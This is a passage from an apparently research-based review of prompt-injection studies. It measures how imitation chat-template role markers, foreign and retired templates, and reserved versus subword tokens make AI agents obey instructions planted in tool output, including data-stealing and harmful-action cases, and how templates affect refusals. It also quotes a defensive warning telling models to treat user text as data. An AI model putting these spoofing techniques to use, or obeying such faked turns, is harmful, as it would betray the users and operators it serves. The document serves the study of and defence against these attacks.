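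| Llama 4, InjecAgent | 50.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 17.1 | 40.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 4, AgentDojo | 1.0 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 9.6 | 31.7 | 23.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 | private |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 6.4 | 27.3 | 40.1 | 2.6 | 7.2 | private |
| Grok-3, InjecAgent | 2.3 | 29.8 | 7.5 | 19.7 | 50.9 | private |
| Grok-3, AgentDojo | 8.2 | 33.2 | 10.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 | private |

With ChatML markers, gpt-oss-120b went from almost never obeying injected instructions on AgentDojo to obeying them in about one case in nine. This is a real effect, but about a fifth the size of Harmony's. On InjecAgent, ChatML had no effect, since the 0.1% result is a single case.

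GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows that a model can respond strongly to its own template and barely at all to any other. Its strongest response to a foreign template was 3.3% on AgentDojo, with Llama 4's headers. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that GLM-4.5 has a separate marker for each role, with the role's name inside it, while the other templates write the role as an ordinary word next to a marker. A model trained only on GLM's format would be less likely to learn that the word "user" between two delimiters opens a turn.

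Foreign templates had opposite effects on Llama 4 in the two benchmarks. On InjecAgent, it followed half of the plain-text instructions, and fewer with each of the six foreign templates. It followed almost none of the plain-text instructions on AgentDojo, but more with each of the six templates. Chang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A foreign header may make an instruction more effective only when the plain-text version would have failed, and otherwise add clutter or make the text look suspicious.

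The six models with public templates show the same split. On AgentDojo, a foreign template beat plain text in 25 of 34 combinations of model and template, and in 11 of them by more than five percentage points. On InjecAgent, it beat plain text in only 12 of 35, and in four of them by more than five points. Most models therefore appear to ignore foreign formats when tested only on InjecAgent, but not when tested only on AgentDojo.

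### Plain-text labels

Chang and colleagues also tested plain-text speaker labels, although they did not present the comparison as such a test. They wrapped the same invented conversation in either each model's native template or simple labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Averaged over the six models and both benchmarks, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time with the native template and 13.8% with the labels. For gpt-oss-120b on AgentDojo, the figures were 55.5% and 3.6%. The gap was smallest for Grok-2 on both benchmarks, which makes sense because its native template is little more than labels. It consists of a separator marker, two line breaks, and then "System:", "Human:" or "Assistant:".

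Apart from its separator, Grok-2's template is close to the format Anthropic used before 2024, so the table's Grok-2 columns fairly indicate how other companies' models respond to "Human:" as a foreign marker. Most of them hardly respond. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, the template did worse than plain text. Chang and colleagues did not test Claude, the model for which the result would matter most.

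*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) also compares labels with real roles. Its experiment gave models conflicting instructions and placed the operator's instruction either in a real system or developer message or in text with a label naming its source. When the operator's instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time as a developer message and between 54% and 63% of the time as labelled text. For Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, the real role did worse than the label in every configuration. Placement may explain this, rather than labels having more authority than real roles, because the Qwen templates put descriptions of available tools in the system turn. Using the real role therefore also moved the instruction next to those descriptions, while the labelled text came after them. In tasks without tools, the real role's disadvantage disappeared. The gpt-oss result is a better guide to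 a label's authority, although placement complicates it too. There, the label had some authority but clearly less than the native role.

### The cases nearest to a retired format

ChatML is an earlier OpenAI format, but OpenAI has not reported training the gpt-oss models on it. Tests of ChatML on gpt-oss therefore may not show how a model treats a format it was previously trained on.

ChatML ranked first among the foreign templates in both kinds of experiment, with the highest Userness on gpt-oss-20b and the highest success rate on gpt-oss-120b in AgentDojo. Its lead in AgentDojo was modest, at 10.8% (95% confidence interval 8.1% to 14.3%), compared with 6.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 template and 6.4% (4.4% to 9.3%) for Google's Gemma 3 template. OpenAI has no known history with Gemma's format, so most of the response to ChatML could come from whatever makes the model respond to Gemma's.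 Other companies' models also use ChatML, so any extra response could come from public text rather than OpenAI's earlier training.

GPT-4o's results are another reason for caution. The model dates from 2024, before OpenAI published Harmony, so it can't have learned that format from public documents. Yet in AgentDojo, Harmony raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, more than ChatML did. GPT-4o might have learned something similar from OpenAI, whose 2024 *Model Spec* already showed another format. That explanation doesn't apply to Kimi-K2's template, which Moonshot published in 2025. It raised the rate on GPT-4o to 31.4%, close to ChatML's 27.3%. Kimi-K2's template has its own opening markers but closes each message with ChatML's end marker. A model therefore seems able to respond strongly to a template it has never seen if parts of it look familiar. If so, gpt-oss's 10.8% response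 to ChatML doesn't prove that it remembers that format.

With GPT-4o, ChatML tripled the success rate on InjecAgent and quadrupled it on AgentDojo. If OpenAI had already moved the model to another format, this might be the study's best example of persistence. If GPT-4o still used ChatML internally, it was responding to its native format, and the result is not an example of persistence. OpenAI has not said which format the model used.

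The other close case is Grok-2's template on Grok-3, since both models come from xAI. It raised the success rate by 17.4 percentage points on InjecAgent (from 2.3% to 19.7%) and by 28.8 on AgentDojo (from 8.2% to 37.0%). These increases reflect something specific to Grok-3, because the template is usually weak. On the seven models outside the Grok family, it never raised the rate by more than 8.5 points on InjecAgent or 3.1 on AgentDojo.

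But all seven templates increased the success rate on Grok-3 in both benchmarks. On InjecAgent, Gemma 3's template (50.9%), ChatML (29.8%) and Kimi-K2's template (21.7%) all did better than Grok-2's. On AgentDojo, Grok-2's template came first, but its confidence interval overlaps with those for ChatML and Gemma 3. Grok-3 is unlikely to remember Google's format better than xAI's, so a strong response to a template isn't reliable evidence of memory.

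Another difficulty is that xAI has not published Grok-3's template, so Grok-3 may still use Grok-2's. The results fit that possibility at least as well as they fit the lingering influence of a retired format. The template affected Grok-2 less than Grok-3. Grok-2's results did not change on InjecAgent and rose from 6.2% to 19.3% on AgentDojo. A retired format would more likely lose influence from one model to the next than gain it. The link between the two Grok models is probably real, but it can't be counted as evidence that a retired format persisted.

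### Does similarity explain the transfer?

Chang and colleagues propose that a foreign template works better the more it resembles the model's own. To measure resemblance, they joined a template's system, user and assistant markers into one string, ran a model on it and averaged the last layer's activations into a single vector. The similarity of two templates is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They used smaller models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and Llama families because the full-sized ones were too expensive to run.

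In AgentDojo, success rates rose with the template's similarity to the model's own. When the templates are ordered by their similarity to Qwen3's, its results fit this pattern well in AgentDojo but badly on the other benchmark.

| Template used on Qwen3, most similar first | AgentDojo success rate (%) | InjecAgent success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| Harmony | 36.0 | 3.0 |
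| Llama 4 | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Grok-2 | 19.2 | 3.1 |
| Plain text, for comparison | 17.5 | 8.6 |

The AgentDojo column follows the predicted order except for the last two templates, whose confidence intervals overlap. On InjecAgent, only Kimi-K2's template works. The other four are practically tied and do worse than plain text, so Harmony gained no advantage from being the second most similar. Chang and colleagues support their hypothesis with a plot that covers only AgentDojo.

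Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 use the same end-of-message marker, so each one's template contains part of the other's native format. ChatML, Qwen3's template, raised the attack success rate on Kimi-K2 from 15.6% to 53.7% on InjecAgent, the largest increase from a foreign template among the open models. Kimi-K2's template raised the rate on Qwen3 by nearly as much. These results may be better evidence of the effect of one native marker than of how far a model generalises to foreign ones.

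A more convincing test replaced the characters of each model's native template with look-alikes from other alphabets. A person would hardly notice the change, but the measured similarity fell below that of any foreign template. Success in AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3, from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss-120b and from 17.2% to 1.5% on Llama 4. These lower rates match the plain-text rates for the first two models and are within a percentage point of the plain-text rate for Llama 4. So a familiar layout isn't enough if the model can't recognise the characters. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the swap changes both the text and the tokens of the markers, so it cannot show which the model needs.

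Similarity summarizes the AgentDojo results reasonably well, but it explains less than it seems to. The measure comes from the model's own activations, which depend on its training. A template might score as similar because its punctuation resembles the native one's, or because the model saw both templates in the same kinds of document. The first would be inference and the second memory, but cosine similarity doesn't distinguish them. For the private models, Chang and colleagues take a high success rate as a sign that the hidden template must be similar. That may be true of GPT-4o and Harmony, but it can't also serve as evidence that similarity causes success.

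Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, suggest that models may accept these markers because they have learned a loose rule for identifying the speaker. A simple, reliable rule is to go back to the last genuine boundary token and read the role word after it, but training doesn't force a model to learn this. In normal conversations, a model would do just as well by looking for the nearest role word that seems to start a message, or by judging from the style. These rules give different answers only when somebody inserts a false header. A model that looked for the nearest role word would accept many foreign headers, including ones that didn't closely resemble its own or that nobody had invented when it was trained. It would also accept its own retired format, even if it kept no memory of having used it.

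This account fits well with the wrapper ranking, in which square brackets around "USER" came second. It fits GLM-4.5 less well, unless that model learned a stricter rule because of its unusual markers.

### Newer models

The models in *ChatInject* are from 2024 and 2025, so its results may not hold for newer ones. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested six more recent models with imitation role markers, which reached the models as ordinary text. A model may refuse an injected instruction only because it would refuse that request from anybody, so they also had the real user send each instruction and compared how often the models followed it in each case. This is a stricter comparison than the usual one. These are the results for AgentDojo's workspace tasks.

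| Model, highest share first | Injected rate as a share of the user's (%) | Obeyed the injected text (%) | Obeyed the real user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 104 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66 | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 22.0 | 34.8 |

For four of the six models, the injected text had about as much authority as the user. In a second test with harmless everyday tasks, such as reading an email and adding a meeting to a calendar, the injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

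These rates are much higher than those for foreign templates in *ChatInject*, but the two experiments are not equivalent. Edelman and colleagues combined the imitation markers with text written to sound like the user, and they assumed that the surrounding software passes tool output on unchanged. The style alone may account for much of the effect, as the probe results would suggest.

To separate the effects of markers and content, the researchers gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked who had sent a particular message. Some conversations had false markers around random text that suggested no speaker, and others had misleading content without any markers. All the models often gave wrong answers in both cases, though some relied more on markers and others more on content. False markers therefore still mislead recent models even when the style of the text doesn't suggest a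 speaker. The developers of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini keep their native templates private, so it is hard to tell how much the imitation markers differed from each model's own. The experiment also wasn't designed to compare a model's retired markers with its current ones.

Nobody appears to have published that comparison for any model. Llama would be an obvious place to start, because Meta has documented both its old and its new headers. Chang and colleagues already have Llama 4's responses to its own template and six foreign ones. Testing it on Llama 3's headers too, along with a few invented ones of the same length and style, would show whether it responds differently to the retired format.

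## Does the model respond to the special token or to the text of the marker?

Native markers in a web page often reach a model as reserved tokens, while foreign markers usually arrive as ordinary text. Chang and colleagues' comparison of native and foreign templates may therefore have measured both how familiar a marker's text is and whether the model receives it as a reserved token. The distinction matters for retired markers, which can lose their reserved tokens while their text stays familiar.

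### The same text in two encodings

In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of the special token from that of the marker's text by keeping the text of a prompt identical and changing only how the tokenizer encoded it. They took cases from InjecAgent, which checks whether a model calls the attacker's tool, and wrapped each injected instruction in an imitation of the model's own turn markers. They encoded every marker as a reserved token in one version and as ordinary subword tokens in another.

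Splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, depending on the model, and an unusual tokenization might change a model's behaviour by itself. The team therefore made a third version, which kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words at the start of the tool's output until the prompt had as many tokens as the subword version. They defined the identity gap as

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(subword)

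where ASR is the attack success rate and "matched" is the version with reserved tokens and the added length. In the direct-harm cases, where the injected instruction asks for a harmful action, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 97.8% of the time in the matched version and 39.7% in the subword version. The gap is 97.8 − 39.7, or about 58 percentage points. The table also shows what happened when the team replaced the markers with plain words such as "System:".

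| Model and attack type | Identity gap (points) | Plain words (%) | Subword encoding (%) | Matched (%) | Reserved tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 58.2 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 50.2 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 60.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 65.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
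| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 58.6 | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 8.1 | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 0.5 | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 |

On three of the four models, most of the effect of a native marker depended on the reserved token. The extra length can't explain this, because it changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points. The disturbance next to the marker can't explain it either, because when the team split the words right after a marker instead, the gap on Llama-3.1 was still above 40 points and the gaps on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B hardly changed.

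Each row of the table covers 400 cases, which the team ran three to five times. The gap was significant in every run except those for Qwen3-8B's data-stealing cases. It also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks, where it was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B, slightly more than in the direct-harm cases. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, the AgentDojo gap was much smaller than the gap in the table. In the banking tasks, for example, the subword encoding cut the success rate on Llama-3.1 from 19.1% to 6.7%.

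These results may explain why GLM-4.5 barely responded to foreign templates in Chang and colleagues' experiment. It responds weakly even to its own system marker when that marker is encoded as text. An imitation of its user marker worked better, succeeding in 35.8% of direct-harm cases with subword encoding, but still far less often than with reserved tokens.

### What the spelling contributes

Qwen3-8B is the exception. In direct-harm cases, its native markers beat plain words by 55 points when encoded as subwords, and using the reserved tokens added only 8 more.

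Zhan and colleagues changed the spelling of the markers to test what the model was recognising. Their lookalike version replaced two letters in each marker's name, which kept its punctuation and length in characters but removed both the reserved token and the familiar word. Success was 31 to 55 points lower than with the matched version, depending on the model, but this drop combines the effects of losing the token and losing the word. The lookalikes were also four tokens longer than the correctly spelled text on three of the model families, and on Llama-3.1 four extra tokens were enough to change the success rate by 11 points.

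A second control avoided both problems. The team capitalised one letter in each marker and compared it with the correct spelling. Both versions were encoded as subwords and had the same length. The capital letter caused a drop of 39 points on Qwen3-8B and 10 on Qwen3-32B. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the difference was no more than about 4 points in either direction.

A capital letter doesn't change what a marker means, so it should have little effect on a model that only inferred the speaker from the look of the text. Qwen3-8B has therefore probably learned the exact spelling. It may have learned the markers as text from documentation, code and other companies' templates, where its native format, ChatML, appears. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the text of a well-known marker could still work in a model that has no reserved token for it.

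Qwen3-8B also seems to need its written reasoning to use the marker's text. When Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the attack succeeded slightly more often with reserved tokens, but its success rate with subword encoding fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The identity gap grew from 8 points to 50 on Qwen3-8B, and from about 18 to 35 on Qwen3-32B. They conclude that a reserved marker affects the model directly, while a model given only the text has to work out that a new turn has begun.

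### When the text alone is enough

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, ran a similar comparison and at first got almost the opposite result. They gave five models simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, and added an instruction to the user's text telling the model to output a particular string. On average, the models obeyed 62.4% of the time when the instruction had no markers, 92.8% when it came with an imitation of a new user turn in ordinary text, and 99.9% when the same imitation used reserved tokens. Imitating the turn boundary in ordinary text therefore added about 30 percentage points, and using reserved tokens added only 7 more.

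For Llama-3.1-8B, the reserved tokens added only 0.3 points, compared with 58 in Zhan and colleagues' direct-harm cases, because the text version already succeeded 99.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows how often each model obeyed with and without this warning.

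| Model | No warning: no markers / text / reserved (%) | Warning: no markers / text / reserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 / 99.7 / 100.0 | 3.7 / 50.0 / 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0 / 67.2 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 23.3 / 99.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8 / 99.0 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 2.4 / 8.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 / 98.0 / 100.0 | 65.2 / 41.2 / 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 100.0 / 98.3 |

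With the warning, reserved tokens added 48 points on Llama-3.1-8B, close to Zhan and colleagues' result, and 76 on Ministral-3-8B. They still made little difference on the other three models. The test can't show a preference for gpt-oss-20b, because that model followed the instruction almost every time, whatever surrounded it.

The reserved tokens sometimes made an imitation less effective. When Yang and colleagues imitated a system turn instead of a user turn, without the warning, the average success rate was 46.9% with reserved tokens and 68.0% with ordinary text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 25.7% and 90.9%. This is probably because real markers close the user's turn and put the instruction in a separate one, while ordinary text leaves it in the message that the model is answering. Reserved tokens helped when Zhan and colleagues placed imitation system turns in a tool's output. So reserved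 tokens can help or hurt an instruction by changing how the model divides up the conversation.

The findings were more consistent for imitated tool results, though only two of the five models have a tool role. On Ministral-3-8B, the imitation never succeeded more than 0.3% of the time as text, and it didn't work with reserved tokens either. On Qwen3.8-27B, it succeeded 66.2% of the time with reserved tokens and 14.5% without them. With the warning, those rates fell to 53.4% and 0.7%.

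Yang and colleagues did not control for the extra tokens, but Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that this matters little. The two studies mostly agree that the marker's text can be enough when nothing opposes the injected instruction, and that the reserved token matters more when something does. A test of a retired marker could therefore easily give a false negative or false positive if the task is too easy or too hard for the instruction.

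### The vector behind the marker

The model uses a reserved token's number only to look up the token's vector. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this vector caused the effect by replacing it at every marker and leaving all other tokens unchanged. The prompt stayed the same length, so this test needed no correction for extra tokens.

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
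|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| The average of the marker's subword vectors | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| For comparison, no reserved token (subword encoding) | 39.8 | 78.2 |

The average of the subword vectors did not restore the effect on either model, so the reserved vector isn't just a compressed version of the marker's text. But the vector of a different reserved token worked about as well as the original. This was a token that marks calls to built-in tools on Llama-3.1 and the end-of-text token on Qwen3-8B, neither of which normally opens a system or user turn. The role names after the markers stayed in the prompt as ordinary words, so the vector may only need to mark a boundary, while the role name identifies the speaker.

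An ordinary token's vector worked just as well on Llama-3.1, so the boundary signal isn't exclusive to reserved tokens. The results also don't show that any reserved token would work, because Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose replacements that were in active use and had well-trained vectors.

### Where the preference comes from

To see when models learn to prefer reserved markers, Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with the assistants made from them. Base models don't reliably stop or call tools, so the team measured logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. They made each model begin a tool call and subtracted the score of the user's tool from the score of the tool in the injected text. The table shows how much this difference rose when the markers were reserved tokens instead of subwords, at equal length.

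| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A rise of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds that the model picks the injected tool over the user's. None of the three base models responded clearly more strongly to the reserved markers than to their text, and two responded more strongly to the text. After post-training, all three responded more strongly to the reserved markers. The effect sizes are hard to compare between models, partly because the team started every tool call in Qwen's format, even for Seed-OSS-36B, which uses a different one.

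Llama 3 is an even clearer case, because its base model apparently had not learned its turn markers. The model page *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* reports that the vectors of the two header markers and the end-of-turn marker are zero in the 8B base model. Daniel Han said the same in a talk published by AI Engineer (2024), and included some 250 spare reserved tokens. The documentation for PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, also describes the extra special tokens in the base model as untrained. A Llama 3 assistant must therefore have learned these markers during post-training.

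Zhan and colleagues suggest that this happens because reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries in post-training, which makes them a reliable signal. The text of a marker is less reliable because it also appears when people write about markers. If they are right, a developer who retires a marker stops reinforcing the signal in post-training, the stage that created it. Their explanation doesn't establish whether the signal then fades, or how quickly.

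### The study that found no effect

Deng and colleagues (2026) had earlier tried almost the same experiment on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion. When they split each marker into single characters, the probability of the injected tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the model responds to text that looks like a tag and doesn't need the special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues applied the same character-by-character split to their own cases. When they let Qwen3-8B write its full response, the attack success rate was 54 percentage points lower than in an equal-length version with reserved tokens. But when they measured the probability as Deng and colleagues had, it fell only from 99.998% to 99.86%. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. Zhan and colleagues therefore attribute the small drop on Qwen3-8B to the probability starting so close to 100% that even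 a large change in the underlying scores barely moved it.

That explains why the probability stayed high, but not how the model could fail so often when it gave the injected tool a probability above 99%. The way Zhan and colleagues reproduced the measurement suggests an answer. They forced the model to start a tool call and then looked at which tool it would name. In normal use, the model first decides whether to call a tool at all, and the encoding affected that decision. In a related run with ordinary subword encoding, the attack succeeded in 74.7% of cases and the model called no tool in another 25%, which seems to account for nearly all the failures.

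The earlier finding may still be right for the injected text that Deng and colleagues optimised. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed version and did not test the optimised one. The result on Qwen3-8B depends on the wording. With a second imitation turn, every encoding succeeded around 94% of the time, so the identity gap was about zero. With a third, the gap was 19 points. On Llama-3.1, the gap was at least 54 points with all three turns. So the dispute is mostly about Qwen3-8B, and the evidence that reserved tokens matter is much stronger on other models.

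### Tokens that a model barely knows

A reserved token can carry a strong signal only if the model has learned it. Models don't learn many of the tokens in their vocabulary, because developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, sometimes from different data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo looked for these under-trained tokens by examining the vectors that represent them. In models with separate input and output vectors for each token, the input vector of a token that never appears in training either keeps its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. The output vectors of unused tokens come to point in similar directions, because training keeps making all these tokens less likely. Land and Bartolo then asked the model to repeat each suspected token and counted it as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

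They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary this way. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, the vectors closely tracked how often each token had appeared. They found an exception in a model called Jamba. The vector of its start-of-text token showed clear signs of training, but the model gave the token a probability of only about one in 100 million when prompted to repeat it. A model can evidently be well trained on a reserved token as input and still almost never output it. A test that only asks a model to repeat an old marker could therefore miss a marker that still affects how the model processes a conversation.

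*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two other ways to search for these tokens. One looks for dense clusters of vectors, and the other looks for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applies Land and Bartolo's method to models for writing code, using entries such as CodeGemma's reserved but unused tokens as examples of what an untrained token looks like.

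Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, ran a broader test that asked models to repeat every vocabulary entry, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task on about 17% of its entries, and Qwen3.8-27B on about 12%. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, partly because a model may fail to spell or count the letters of a token that it otherwise uses correctly.

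Tang and colleagues then encoded the same text with other tokens, choosing the best replacement for each entry. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the failures on average. In one example, a model that received the name "fortawesome" as a single token described a game about building forts. When the name was split into several tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons.

The model gets more information from a rare word's pieces than from its single token, because it has seen the pieces far more often. With a native turn marker, it usually gets more from the single token, because post-training has used that token at every boundary. A reserved vocabulary entry therefore gives a marker influence only if the model has learned to use it.

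### Three things that can happen to a retired marker

Zhan and colleagues tested only markers in current use, so we can only infer how models respond to retired ones. The response depends on what the developer did with the retired marker in the tokenizer.

Some retired markers never had a reserved token. Anthropic's "Human:" label is one, if it has left Claude's template. Llama 2's instruction tags are another, and *PyTorch's Fine-tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* shows the tokenizer splitting them into three ordinary pieces. ChatML's markers are similar in gpt-oss, since they are not among its tokenizer's named special tokens. The response to ChatML that Ye and colleagues measured in that model must therefore have come from the markers' text.

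The nearest comparison for these markers is the subword column in Zhan and colleagues' results, which suggests a modest effect on models like Llama-3.1 and a large one on models like Qwen3-8B. But this comparison could understate the effect of a marker that was always text. A model trained on Llama 2's tags learned those exact subword pieces as turn boundaries, while Llama-3.1 normally receives its own markers as reserved tokens, so training would have taught it little about the subword pieces that spell them.

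Ministral-3-8B comes closer to a real test, because Yang and colleagues' text version resembles Mistral's first format, whose tags were ordinary text. Without the warning, the correctly spelled text tags raised the success rate from 3% to 67%, and misspelled tags raised it to 77%. With the warning, both reached about 23%. If the model had retained the old format, the correct spelling should have worked better. Instead, the model seems to have treated any text shaped like a turn as a turn. This evidence comes from one small model, which may never have trained on the old encoding, and the tags made almost no difference when the instruction was worded differently.

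A marker may also keep its reserved token after the developer stops using it. Such a token differs from a spare token that was never used. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examined 99 deliberately unused tokens in Gemma 3 and found that their vectors were more alike than those of ordinary tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on reasoning problems with these tokens as symbols, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy, compared with about 500 for letters or adjectives. A never-used token has little meaning for the model, so it is unlikely to work as a turn marker by itself.

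A token that once marked real turns starts from a trained vector. If the model has separate reading and writing vectors, and the old token never appears in the new training data, only weight decay changes its reading vector. Weight decay is a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After *n* steps with learning rate *η* and decay strength *λ*, the vector *e* is

*e<sub>n</sub>* = (1 − *ηλ*)<sup>*n*</sup> *e*<sub>0</sub>

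With plausible values for post-training, such as *η* = 0.00001, *λ* = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the vector would keep 99% of its length and its exact direction. A long pretraining run with *η* = 0.0003 and 100,000 steps would leave about 5% of its length. The rest of the network also changes during training, so the model might stop responding to the vector even if the vector remains. In models such as Gemma, which use the same vector for input and output, training also moves the vector whenever the model learns not to output the token.

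A retired marker of this kind is the most likely to keep its full effect, at least after a short retraining. The replacement test supports this, because another trained reserved vector worked nearly as well as the right one. A long vector alone would not prove it. A reader of *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* objected that vector length reflects several influences, and that the usual argument from weight decay assumes separate vectors for reading and writing tokens. An experimenter would still have to put the old token in a prompt and measure the model's response.

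The developer can instead rename the entry or reuse its number. The model then receives the old text as ordinary tokens, while anything it learned about the old special token stays attached to the number. In *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an unofficial version of OpenAI's tokenizer library, number 200018 is an end-of-prompt token in GPT-4o's tokenizer, but gpt-oss's tokenizer also gives it the name of a reserved placeholder. OpenAI used the newer tokenizer throughout gpt-oss's training, so gpt-oss probably learned no older meaning for that number.

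Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* replaces the control tokens used up to Gemma 3. The new turn markers have token IDs 105 and 106, the same IDs as the old turn markers in Gemma 3, and the old spellings are no longer special tokens. If Google had continued training from Gemma 3's weights, this renaming would have given the new spellings everything the model had learned about the old markers, and the model could have recognized the old spellings only as ordinary text. If Gemma 4 started from new weights, reusing the IDs would not have transferred anything Gemma 3 had learned.

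## Do refusals and abilities carry over when the format changes?

A chat model usually still answers the user when the whole conversation is in a foreign format, but its refusals are less predictable. Some models refuse harmful requests as reliably as in their native format, while others comply with most of them. Nearly all the evidence concerns foreign formats, but two studies trained models further in a new format and then tested them in their old one, which is close to what happens when a developer replaces a template.

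### The same requests in four formats

The best-known test is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023 and 2024. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and wrote each one in the model's native template, with no template, with the "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:" labels of the open model Vicuna, and in ChatML. They counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. They also scored the responses with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of responses without a refusal phrase, then the percentage that Llama Guard 2 judged harmful.

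| Model | Native template | No template | Vicuna's labels | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 10.8 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | native | 52.3 / 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | 86.2 / 77.7 | no result |

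Llama 3 refused almost everything in both foreign formats, so either one was enough to trigger its trained assistant behavior, including refusals. With no template, it failed to refuse about two thirds of the requests. GPT-3.5, by contrast, refused no more often with Vicuna's labels than with no template.

Whether a model refuses requests in a foreign format therefore depends heavily on the model. Vicuna and Llama 2 share a vocabulary and split ChatML's markers into the same pieces, yet Vicuna failed to refuse 52.3% of the requests in ChatML and Llama 2 only 5.6%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary can't explain the results. The strength of the safety training may explain more, since Llama 2 refused more reliably than Vicuna in every format given to both.

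Mistral's model refused more often in both foreign formats than in its own. Perhaps its training data included copied ChatGPT conversations that used these formats' labels and contained many refusals, but nobody has tested this.

The team could not run the test on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 because Anthropic's interface did not let customers change the template. The results therefore don't show how Claude would have handled a conversation in a different format.

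### Where the decision to refuse takes place

Later work on model internals helps explain why the template matters so much. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the tokens that a template puts between the user's request and the answer. The model reads these tokens last before it writes, so they can collect information from the whole request.

The team ran six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families on pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length. While a model processed the harmful request, they replaced some of the information its final token drew from earlier positions with the corresponding information from the harmless request. They did this either at the template tokens or at the request tokens, and used a linear probe to estimate whether the model was about to comply. Replacing the information at the template tokens moved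 the models strongly towards complying, even when the team changed only a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Replacing it at the request tokens had much less effect in most of the models. The decision to refuse evidently depends more on the information collected at the template tokens than on the words of the request.

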